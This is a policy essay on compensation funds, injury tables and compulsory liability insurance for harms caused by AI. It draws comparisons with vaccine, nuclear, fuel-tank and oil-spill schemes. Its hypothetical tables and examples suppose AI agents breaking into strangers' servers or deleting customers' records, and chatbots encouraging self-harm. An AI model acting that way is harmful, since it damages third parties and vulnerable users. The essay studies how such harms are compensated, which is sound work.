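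The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would update the tax and compensation limits but mostly leave the table's scientific questions alone. It would raise the tax from $0.75 to $2.20, or $6.60 for an MMR vaccine, which would bring in about $384 million a year at 2025 volumes. It would also raise both $250,000 limits to $600,000, but consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1986, so even the new limits would be worth less than the original ones. Finally, the bill would require at least ten special masters and cover COVID-19 vaccines, which currently fall under a much less generous programme.

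### A programme with no tax

In 2005 Congress created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program for injuries from vaccines, drugs and other products used in public health emergencies. Manufacturers received broad immunity from lawsuits, but they pay no special tax to fund the program, which is funded by annual appropriations.

| | Routine vaccines | Emergency countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
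| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Annual appropriations |
| Who decides | Special master, with appeals to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Legal fees | The programme usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,733 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,423 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 (50% of those decided) | 135 (1.8% of those decided) |
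| Paid to claimants | $5.0 billion | Just over $13 million |

HRSA's figures for routine vaccines run to August 2026, and KFF's figures for countermeasures run to March 2026. The countermeasures programme had paid only 81 people, three of whom together received about $10 million. Three-quarters of the payments were for less than $10,000. About 75% of the claims concerned COVID-19 vaccines.

The missing tax is probably not the main reason for this record. Claimants must meet a higher standard of proof, and COVID-19 vaccines have no injury table, although Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that the health department is preparing one. The programme also pays only for medical costs and lost income that nobody else has covered, and nothing for pain and suffering, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation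 to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026). Still, the programme shows the danger of granting immunity first and leaving compensation to later budgets. KFF found little public information about how much money, if any, its fund now holds.

### Why a flat tax does little to deter

Suppose two manufacturers each sell ten million doses of a vaccine against one disease. The first vaccine injures ten people and the second injures 100. At the average 2025 award of $138,000 a person, the fund pays $1.4 million for the first vaccine and $13.8 million for the second. Each company pays $7.5 million in tax. If the second manufacturer spent $3 million to halve its injuries, the fund would save $6.9 million, but the manufacturer's tax would not change.

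Until 1997, Congress taxed different types of vaccine at different rates, such as $4.56 for a dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine. Two companies making the same type still paid the same rate. Congress then adopted the flat rate, which is simpler and lets the government add a new vaccine without estimating its risk.

A flat rate is tolerable for vaccines because there are other safeguards. The Food and Drug Administration has to approve a vaccine before a company can sell it, and the 1986 law also set up a national system for reporting side effects. A manufacturer whose vaccine proved dangerous could lose its market. No American regulator has to approve a chatbot before its release, so replacing lawsuits with a flat charge would harm safety more for AI than for vaccines.

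Dividing a fund's actual costs among providers would help only a little. If five providers shared the bill equally, a provider would save only $16 by adding the $20 check to the shop's AI agent, so it would leave the check out. The fund could instead bill each provider for a share of the awards for injuries its own product caused. In this example, any share above 25% would make the check worth adding. Only injuries that nobody could trace to a product would then need a charge on the whole industry.

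### Which AI injuries could go on a table

An injury table works when the injury is easy to recognise, the exposure can be dated, and the product causes most injuries that fit the description. Some accidents involving AI meet these conditions quite well. The entries below are hypothetical.

| Injury | What the victim would have to show | What would defeat the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a stranger's server | Server records that lead to the agent | Evidence that someone else caused the damage |
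| An agent deletes a customer's records | A log of the deletion, reported within 30 days | An instruction to delete them |
| A model gives a patient the wrong dose | The recommended dose, and a reaction within the period known for that drug | Another drug or illness that explains the reaction |
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | The software was in control at the time | Another driver forced the collision |

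If a shop had ordered the break-in, the fund should still pay the server's owner and then recover what it could from the shop. The fund should also presume in the victim's favour when a provider has failed to keep the relevant logs.

Psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence are much harder to list. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, and someone who talks to it every night has no single date of exposure. Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users has a first episode of psychosis each year for unrelated reasons. A rule that presumed causation for any episode within a week of using ChatGPT would cover all 100,000 cases. Compensating them at the average vaccine award would cost $13.8 billion a year, about a third of OpenAI's revenue.

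A narrower entry could require a record showing that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or discouraged the user from getting help, shortly before the injury. Some families would then avoid the hardest part of proving causation. The entry would not fully cover a claim like the Raines', which also concerns the product's design. Families would have to prove that part individually, as claimants do for injuries outside the vaccine table.

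An injury table suits discrimination and job losses even less. An applicant rejected by a model might have lost to a better candidate anyway, and a worker might have lost a job because of AI, a recession or a bad manager.

### Paying by probability

The usual legal test pays a victim everything if the product more likely than not caused the injury, and nothing otherwise. A fund could pay in proportion to the probability instead. If people who use a product have *R* times the risk of an injury that similar people have without it, the probability that the product caused a given user's injury is roughly

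*p* = (*R* − 1)/*R*.

If use doubles the risk, *p* is 50%. If it raises the risk by a quarter, *R* is 1.25 and *p* is 20%. Suppose 100 users of a chatbot each suffer a breakdown and lose $500,000 as a result, and 80 of them would have suffered one anyway. The chatbot has caused $10 million of harm, but nobody can tell which 20 people it hurt.

| Rule | Payment to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
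| More likely than not | Nothing | $0 |
| Presumption of causation | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Proportional payment | $100,000 | $10 million |

Proportional payment gets the total right, so charging the provider that total would give it the right incentive. It works less well as compensation, because the 20 people whom the chatbot hurt would recover a fifth of their losses and four-fifths of the money would go to people it did not hurt. The formula can also understate causation if a product brings forward a breakdown that would otherwise have happened years later.

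Britain has used a version of this rule for nuclear workers with cancer. Its scheme pays a quarter of the full award when the probability that radiation caused the cancer is between 20% and 30%, half between 30% and 40%, three-quarters between 40% and 50%, and the full award from 50%. The 20% minimum matters because small claims can cost more to process than they pay. Without a minimum, a person with a $500,000 loss and a 1% probability of causation would receive $5,000. By comparison, in 2025 the American vaccine programme spent about $49,000 on legal fees for each petition it decided.

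The British scheme can draw on decades of radiation research, and employers measured many workers' doses. Nobody has comparable figures for chatbots. Until randomised releases of new safeguards or similar studies provide them, a fund that paid according to the probability that a chatbot caused the injury would mostly base its payments on guesses. It could start with injuries for which researchers have a credible comparison group.

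### Should providers gain immunity?

Immunity would make providers' costs more predictable, and a small company that one large verdict would ruin might survive paying into a fund. Victims could also benefit if the fund paid them in months rather than the years a lawsuit might take. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a similar exchange for robots, in which manufacturers, owners or users who contributed to a compensation fund might receive limited liability.

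Congress protected vaccine makers because companies were leaving a market that public health depended on. AI providers are not leaving theirs, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while courts were hearing lawsuits against the industry. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would be a worse deal for the public than the vaccine law because it would require developers to publish safety reports but not to pay into a fund.

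A more limited exchange would be reasonable. A family that accepted payment could transfer its claim to the fund, which would sue the provider if the provider had been careless. Suppose the fund paid a family $600,000 and later won $5 million in court. It could keep $600,000 plus its legal costs and give the family the rest. The family would get money quickly, the provider would still have a reason to be careful, and evidence about how the product failed would still come out in court. Providers would have less certainty than vaccine makers do, but they would face one experienced claimant instead of many families. The fund would need enough independence and money to sue its largest contributors.

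### Proposals for AI funds

A proposed European Union fund would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm from AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Providers would pay into the fund, and distributors would pay on behalf of providers based outside the EU. The fund would stay small because it would leave property damage to the courts and cover only high-risk systems. But that category, which includes systems that screen job applicants, does not generally include ordinary chatbots, so a family like the Raines might get nothing.

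New Zealand avoids this problem for many physical injuries because its public accident scheme covers them whatever product was involved. Since 1974 the scheme has compensated people regardless of fault and largely barred them from suing for the same injury. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car would have the same cover as one hit by a human driver. But the scheme covers psychological harm only in certain circumstances, so it would be much less help to someone who became mentally ill after talking to a chatbot.

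In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers victims in countries with weak courts and insurance markets. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international organisations ran a no-fault compensation scheme for vaccine injuries that reached even conflict zones, and Tran sees it as one possible model for cross-border harm from AI. Under such a scheme, a user in a poor country could claim compensation without suing an American company in an American court.

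Tran also reports a serious objection to government-backed funds. Vaccines protect even people who don't take them, whereas private companies develop AI largely for commercial gain. If taxpayers covered the harm, these companies would keep the profits without bearing the losses and would have less reason to be careful. Tran notes that many scholars support no-fault compensation, but far fewer want the state to pay for all of it unless the government runs the AI system or benefits directly from it.

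The objection is convincing against a fund like the countermeasures programme, where manufacturers receive immunity and taxpayers pay. It is weaker when providers supply the money. A government could lend a new fund the money for early claims, as long as the law required providers to repay the loan through later contributions.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive relies primarily on lawsuits, with compensation funds as an optional addition. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers of defective products, including software and AI systems, liable without proof of carelessness. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

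The directive makes that easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. These rules matter more because the EU never adopted its separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

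The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a family could sue over a chatbot that caused a breakdown. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes, so if the shop's agent wrecked a company's server, the owner would have to rely on other laws to recover the $1 million. The directive also does not allow claims for discrimination or invasions of privacy alone.

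Article 8 lets member states use existing compensation schemes, or create new ones, for victims who cannot obtain damages because nobody is liable under the directive or because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. A provider can usually escape liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have found the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a scheme could compensate victims in those cases. This defence may come up often with AI models, because their makers often cannot explain a particular answer.

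Under the clause, such schemes should preferably not use public revenues, which suggests that providers or their insurers would contribute instead. The clause permits national schemes but does not require them, and it concerns damage from defective products. A country that wanted to pay victims without proof of a defect would have to design a broader fund under its own law. Without any fund, a victim who wins a claim against a bankrupt start-up may collect nothing unless the start-up had insurance.

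## Compulsory liability insurance

A law could make the start-up buy liability insurance before it sold anything. If it later went bankrupt, its insurer would still have to pay a victim who won in court, up to the policy's limit. Massachusetts imposed a similar rule on car owners in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

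A mandate can also prevent accidents, if the insurer charges careless providers more, refuses to cover the riskiest uses or insists on inspections.

### One insurer, two providers

Suppose two providers, A and B, each supply the AI agent from the earlier example to 100,000 shops. Only provider A has added the $20 check that blocks most break-ins. Each accident costs a stranger $1 million, and every victim receives full compensation. The insurer charges 25% more than the claims it expects to pay, to cover its own costs and profit.

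| | Provider A, with the check | Provider B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident per shop each year | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected accidents a year | 2 | 10 |
| Expected claims | $2 million | $10 million |
| Premium | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |

Adding the check would cost Provider B $2 million a year and cut its premium by $10 million. Until it does so, B pays $125 per shop for insurance while A pays $25, so B will struggle to match A's prices.

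This depends on the insurer being able to tell the two providers apart. If it knows only that they have similar sales, it will charge both the average, $7.5 million. Adding the check would then save B nothing. Provider A could save $2 million a year by removing its own check, at least until the insurer noticed the extra claims and raised both premiums.

A deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays itself, gives a company a reason to buy the check even when the insurer can't tell whether it has. The check prevents eight accidents a year at B, so it pays for itself once the deductible reaches $250,000 per accident. An uninsured, strictly liable company needed the same amount in assets before it would buy the check. But a start-up with $50,000 can't pay that deductible, so the insurer has to rely on premiums and inspections for the companies that most need a mandate.

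### Liability and limits

A policy covers only what its holder legally owes. If just one in ten victims could win damages, the premiums would fall to $250,000 for A and $1.25 million for B. The check would then save B $1 million in premiums but cost it $2 million, so B would leave it out. If the law gave providers complete immunity, premiums would fall almost to zero and the insurer would have no reason to ask about checks.

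California's SB 53 is a safety law that gives insurers little to price. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that the law requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but limits financial penalties and doesn't assign liability for harm. Victims can still sue under ordinary state law, but SB 53 would add almost nothing to the effect of an insurance requirement.

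The required limit matters as well. Take a deployer with almost no assets, whose policy covers each accident up to a limit of *L*. With the insurer's 25% markup, the check cuts the yearly premium per shop by

1.25 × *L* × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) = *L*/10,000.

With a limit of $50,000, the check is worth $5 to the deployer, who won't spend $20 on it. The limit has to be at least $200,000 for the savings on the premium to cover the cost of the check. A $50,000 limit would also leave the owner of the wrecked server $950,000 short.

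An insurance mandate does less to prevent harm when the company can already pay for the damage. Anthropic could replace a $1 million server from cash, so liability alone gives it a reason to avoid damaging one, and insurance might weaken that reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions lower the risk by more than moral hazard raises it. Trout expects insurers to add least where accidents are small or the victims are customers, because customers who dislike the risk can already switch to another provider.

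### Fuel tanks and oil wells

The most direct comparison of a fund with private insurance comes from petrol stations. Federal law requires owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. Owners in Michigan could meet this requirement through a state fund, which charged no more for an old, corroding tank than for a new one. The fund ran out of money in 1995. Owners then had to buy cover from private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

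In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), the economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White followed individual facilities over 14 years and found that switching to private insurance for clean-up costs cut leaks by more than 20%. Leaks fell because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks before they failed. The switch prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage, or roughly $130,000 a leak.

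Both before and after 1995, tank owners had to prove that they could pay, so the improvement came from the pricing, not the requirement. A state fund that charged by tank age might have done as well. The flat tax behind the American vaccine fund has the same weakness as Michigan's old scheme. But tanks are unusually easy to insure. An inspector can check a tank's age and material in an afternoon. Insurers also had years of records on which kinds of tank leaked, but no insurer has comparable records for AI agents.

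Oil and gas producers in Texas must plug their wells when they finish with them, but a small company could pump the oil, go bankrupt and leave the plugging to the state. Under a 2001 law, Texas began to require bonds from producers who had previously used cheaper alternatives. A bond is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state if the producer does not. A blanket bond was $25,000 for a company with ten wells or fewer and $250,000 for one with 100 or more.

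In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower used the state's administrative records to study the change. After the requirement took effect, small producers did less environmental damage and produced less. Most of their lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, which had done more harm than it was worth, stopped.

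This is good evidence that compulsory security changes the behaviour of companies that would otherwise escape their debts, and that part of the benefit comes from driving some of them out of the market. In Texas the larger companies were cleaner, so moving business to them helped. Nobody has shown that large AI deployers are more careful than small ones, and a mandate that only moved business to the biggest companies could reduce competition without preventing many accidents. Bonds also create less moral hazard than insurance, because an insurer or bank that pays out on a bond can demand the money back from the producer.

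### The lesson of cyber insurance

Software is closer to AI than fuel tanks are, and insurance has a worse record with software. Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, describe this record in a Lawfare essay. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people that hackers had stolen their data. Lawsuits followed, and companies bought insurance against them. By 2015 a breach cost the average company $1.07 million in legal expenses, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

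In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand this market. It expected insurers to learn which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this never happened. Insurers sent out long questionnaires instead of testing customers' systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry. Under that method, the two providers in the example would each pay $7.5 million.

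Bad data was part of the problem. Many companies never reported their breaches, and hackers changed tactics as soon as defences improved. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020 and led to steep price rises. Insurers also had a reason to avoid recording details of an incident, because the victims' lawyers might obtain them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, since even its developers are unsure how to secure it. They would prefer governments to require tests, audits and reports of harm from the start.

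Their account does not measure how secure companies would have been without insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard across industry. The two accounts are compatible, because insurers can spread a precaution that is simple to describe and easy to verify even if they are poor judges of a whole system. They could probably insist that every AI agent keep logs and work with restricted permissions. It would be much harder to use an insurance form to assess whether a chatbot will respond well to a suicidal teenager.

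Insurers can also afford to examine large customers more closely than small ones. An insurer that collects $12.5 million a year from provider B can easily spend $500,000 testing its agent, whereas one that collects $5,000 from a small business has to rely on a questionnaire. The cyber experience is therefore a stronger warning against a mandate for thousands of deployers than against one for a handful of large providers.

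### Insurers or auditors

Trout argues for a mandate of that narrower kind. Companies that build the most advanced models are racing for market share, and each would benefit from rivals' safety research without paying for it. Young companies also tend to have overconfident founders. Liability alone may not overcome these problems when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Trout would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. They would not be allowed to insure themselves through a subsidiary instead.

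A single insurer could not lose customers to a rival that asked fewer questions, which Trout says is one way insurers have failed as regulators. But it could overcharge or go easy on the companies that own it, so the government would have to watch its prices and standards. Trout's argument rests on economic theory and case studies from other industries, not data about AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

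Private certification, as in Ball's proposal, is the rival to compulsory insurance. Connecticut will license up to five private auditors in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest American developers to hire one. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that the developers would usually choose and pay these auditors. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave those that wanted repeat business a reason to be lenient. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it approves a dangerous developer.

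Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who worried about electricity because they paid for fire damage. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because an unsafe toaster endangers the people who buy it. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server, the victim is not the customer, so the agent's maker faces no such pressure from buyers.

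Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge the models itself. Insurers would base premiums on the computing power that went into a model, the results of safety tests and how customers use it. They would charge extra where they could not tell how dangerous a model was, which would reward developers for letting outsiders examine it. Policies would last a year, and a big change, such as releasing a model for anyone to download, would trigger a new assessment.

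Developers would choose their insurers and could look for a lenient one. Weil answers that an insurer that charges too little loses money. This argument is convincing for accidents that happen every year but much weaker for rare ones, because an insurer could collect low premiums for a decade before anything went wrong. Insurers have also misjudged risks before, as cyber insurers did with ransomware. Weil concedes the point for extreme catastrophes, which would bankrupt the insurer anyway, and therefore proposes requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones.

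Insurers and auditors can also work together. AIUC covers only companies that meet its safety standard for AI agents, and outside testers check them every three months. CSIS recommends licensed auditors partly because insurers could rely on their findings. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the auditor proposal, sponsored the CSIS study. The combination still makes sense, because the auditor has to satisfy an insurer that loses money if the reports it uses to set prices are wrong.

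### The market in late 2026

Many insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, drafted a standard generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance, the policy that covers most businesses when they injure someone or damage property. The exclusion took effect on January 1, 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions, and that regulators have approved over 80% of the requests.

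The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest exclusions, covering any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer slipped on a shop's wet floor and claimed that an AI system had scheduled the cleaning, the insurer might refuse to pay, even if the shop had never used AI. Other insurers have been more cautious. AIG obtained the right to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to use it.

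An analysis by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Cover was available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. The number of exclusions overstates the gap in cover, because no policy is expected to cover every risk. Bodily injury and damage to physical property from faulty AI were insurable, as was discrimination by hiring software.

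Many older policies also cover AI by accident, without ever mentioning it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict, partly because of this "silent" cover, that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They expect specialist policies to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right in the long run, but cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature. Silent cover is also uncertain until a court rules on it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge decided that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. An AI company's insurers might make the same argument when families sue over the design of its chatbot.

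Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay out when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers up to $25 million for errors, invented answers and breaches of regulations, while AIUC offers up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. But some policies are narrower than they look. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that build or run their own generative models, but not those that use someone else's, such as ChatGPT.

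Those excluded businesses need cover because their suppliers accept little of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that had paid OpenAI $30,000 in that period and then lost $1 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $30,000, unless an exception applied, such as the one for some copyright claims. The limit does not bind people outside the contract, but they may still find it easier to sue the deployer, which may have no insurance for the claim.

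### What Anthropic and OpenAI can buy

The largest providers are short of cover too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Insurance Journal (2025) notes that another source put the figure much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that develop models.

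Anthropic filed a prospectus to list its shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. In it, the company warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm that AI incidents could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also said one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

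These warnings do not show how much cover Anthropic has or how likely a catastrophe is, because companies fill prospectuses with warnings so that investors cannot later claim they were not told about a risk. Anthropic's actual bills are more informative. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) points out that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using some of its own funds, but that it is unclear how much. Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

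### Where the law already requires cover

No jurisdiction appears to require general liability insurance from companies that develop chatbots or AI agents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require it, as they do for nuclear power. The leading bills in Congress rely on liability, auditors and penalties instead.

Self-driving cars are the exception, because lawmakers could build on the insurance that cars already needed. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, and any dispute over the software is between two companies that can afford experts. The insurer may refuse to pay an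 owner who was hurt after tampering with the software or ignoring an update they knew was critical for safety, so owners still have a reason to be careful.

In California, a manufacturer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages before it tests self-driving cars on public roads. It can do so with insurance, a bond or proof that it has the money itself. That amount would cover most single accidents, but it is about 2% of what the Florida jury awarded in the Tesla case, so it looks low for the worst ones.

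Both laws rely on cars having registration numbers, accidents usually leaving a police report, and insurers having priced collisions for a century. Most AI products have no equivalent. The British arrangement could work for AI agents that act on the internet if victims could find out whose agent had caused the damage. It would be less useful to the families of people who died after talking to a chatbot, because they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

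### If insurers refuse to sell

Requiring insurance that nobody will sell can amount to a ban. Nearly all major oil terminals require visiting ships to carry liability cover for spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that cover for ships carrying Iranian crude. The tankers could no longer unload, and Iran's oil exports plummeted, as CSIS recounts. The allies intended that result, but a legislature that only meant to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause might ban them unintentionally if no insurer would cover them.

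Weil thinks the system is working if a company has to slow down because it can't afford its premium. That is fair when the premium reflects the danger, as it did for the owners of old fuel tanks in Michigan, but not when insurers refuse everybody because they can't measure the risk. Provider A would then be shut out along with provider B, and neither would gain anything from the check. A mandate depends on stricter liability, which also makes such refusals more likely. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the usual case for making AI sellers strictly liable is biased because it leaves out how wider liability would affect insurance.

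A workable mandate would require insurance up to the limits that insurers already sell and let companies cover the rest with other security. If the law required $500 million from a large provider, the provider could buy a $50 million policy and set aside $450 million in cash or bank guarantees. That $450 million would be about 0.3% of the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available at the end of September. The policy should pay first and the security afterwards. The insurer would then pay for Provider B's ten accidents a year, so it would have good reason to ask why B had no check. If the law let B put up the whole amount itself, or use an insurer that it owned, victims would still have a source of money, but no outsider would have a financial stake in B's safety.

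A small deployer can't set aside $450 million and shouldn't have to. Its required insurance limit could depend on what its product can do, with a low figure for software that only drafts emails and at least $1 million per accident for an agent that can reach other people's servers. Specialist policies already cover that much, although a deployer with a poor record might not find an insurer.

Governments can also make the risk easier to insure. From 2020 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, phased in a rule requiring its insurers to state in each policy whether cyberattacks were covered, and regulators could demand the same for AI. CSIS disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about how much insurers can improve safety, but both want regulators to collect data on AI incidents. Illinois has passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within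 72 hours. With a few years of such reports, insurers might sell more than $50 million of cover to one company, but they would still be reluctant to insure thousands of companies that all run the same model.

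## Losses too large for one company or insurer

This example shows why insurers hesitate to cover thousands of companies that run the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of a faulty model. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, and collects $125 million in premiums. If the faults are independent, $200 million would pay every claim in more than 99% of years.

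Suppose instead that all 1,000 deployers use one model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits all of them. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would have to save every premium for 80 years to cover that loss. Spreading its customers evenly over three models with independent faults would cut the largest loss from one fault to about $3.3 billion, which is still 27 years of premiums.

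*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so insurers can't spread their customers across many more providers than that. CSIS compares the danger of this concentration to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update to a security program crashed computers around the world.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

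A single provider can pose the same problem. The figures below are for a hypothetical provider worth $20 billion that is liable for all the harm it causes.

| Kind of year | Chance | Harm | Chance × harm | Chance × what the provider can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | $20 million | $19.8 million | $19.8 million |
| Bad | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $500 billion | $500 million | $20 million |
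| Total | | | $529.8 million | $49.8 million |

Catastrophes make up 94% of the expected harm, although they happen only once in a thousand years. The provider can expect to pay only 9% of the total, because it can pay no more than the $20 billion it is worth. If *L* is the harm in a year and *A* is what the provider is worth, society's expected cost is the average of *L*, while the provider's is the average of the smaller of *L* and *A*.

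Suppose a safeguard cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of a catastrophe. It would reduce society's expected losses by $250 million a year but the provider's by only $10 million, so the provider would leave it out. This is the judgment-proof problem again, but here it applies even to a very rich company, because the company could not pay for all the harm.

Past claims would give little warning, because about nine times in ten, a ten-year record would show nothing worse than ordinary years. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests having insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as the US government already requires for terrorist attacks. Insurers would then at least have to consider the last row of the table, though they would still be guessing at the 0.1% figure.

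Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb a disaster costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They treat anything above $50 billion as almost uninsurable. The attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed about $42 billion of property in today's money, and insurers responded by excluding terrorism from their policies. Many bank loans required terrorism cover, so major construction projects stopped until the federal government intervened. An AI disaster could likewise leave businesses without insurance long after the first victims filed their claims.

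### Nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers would not cover a nuclear reactor accident on their own. It passed the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost and limits how much they can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

A nuclear reactor's owner must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, which pays for damage first. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. They owe this "retrospective premium" only after an accident, and the American Nuclear Society notes that they can pay it in annual instalments. If a court finds that the money may still fall short, each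 owner may have to pay up to 5% more.

The industry's liability ends at about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The table applies these rules to accidents of different sizes.

| Damage | Paid by the site's insurer | Paid by all reactor owners | Charge per reactor | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
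| $2 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $15.8 million | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $3.7 billion |
| $200 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $183.7 billion |

Under this scheme, Congress has committed itself only to decide whether victims need more relief. The law does not promise further payment, although people often describe the federal government as the last payer.

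The site's insurance was enough to cover the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, and some did. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million available at the time.

The retrospective premium does little to reward care, since the owner of a badly run reactor pays the same as everyone else. It gives each owner a small reason to worry about how safely others run their reactors, because each reactor's share of the excess is about 1%. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the industry owns, may be a stronger influence. Owners must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for stabilising and cleaning up the plant itself, and only this company sells it. Trout and colleagues consider the company critical to the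 industry's self-regulation.

### Oil spills

When a ship spills oil, its owner pays first. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires owners to show that they can pay up to a limit, which they usually do by carrying insurance. Under the limits set in 2023, the owner of a large double-hulled tanker could owe up to $2,500 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume), or $250 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The limit does not apply if the owner's gross negligence or breach of federal safety rules caused the spill.

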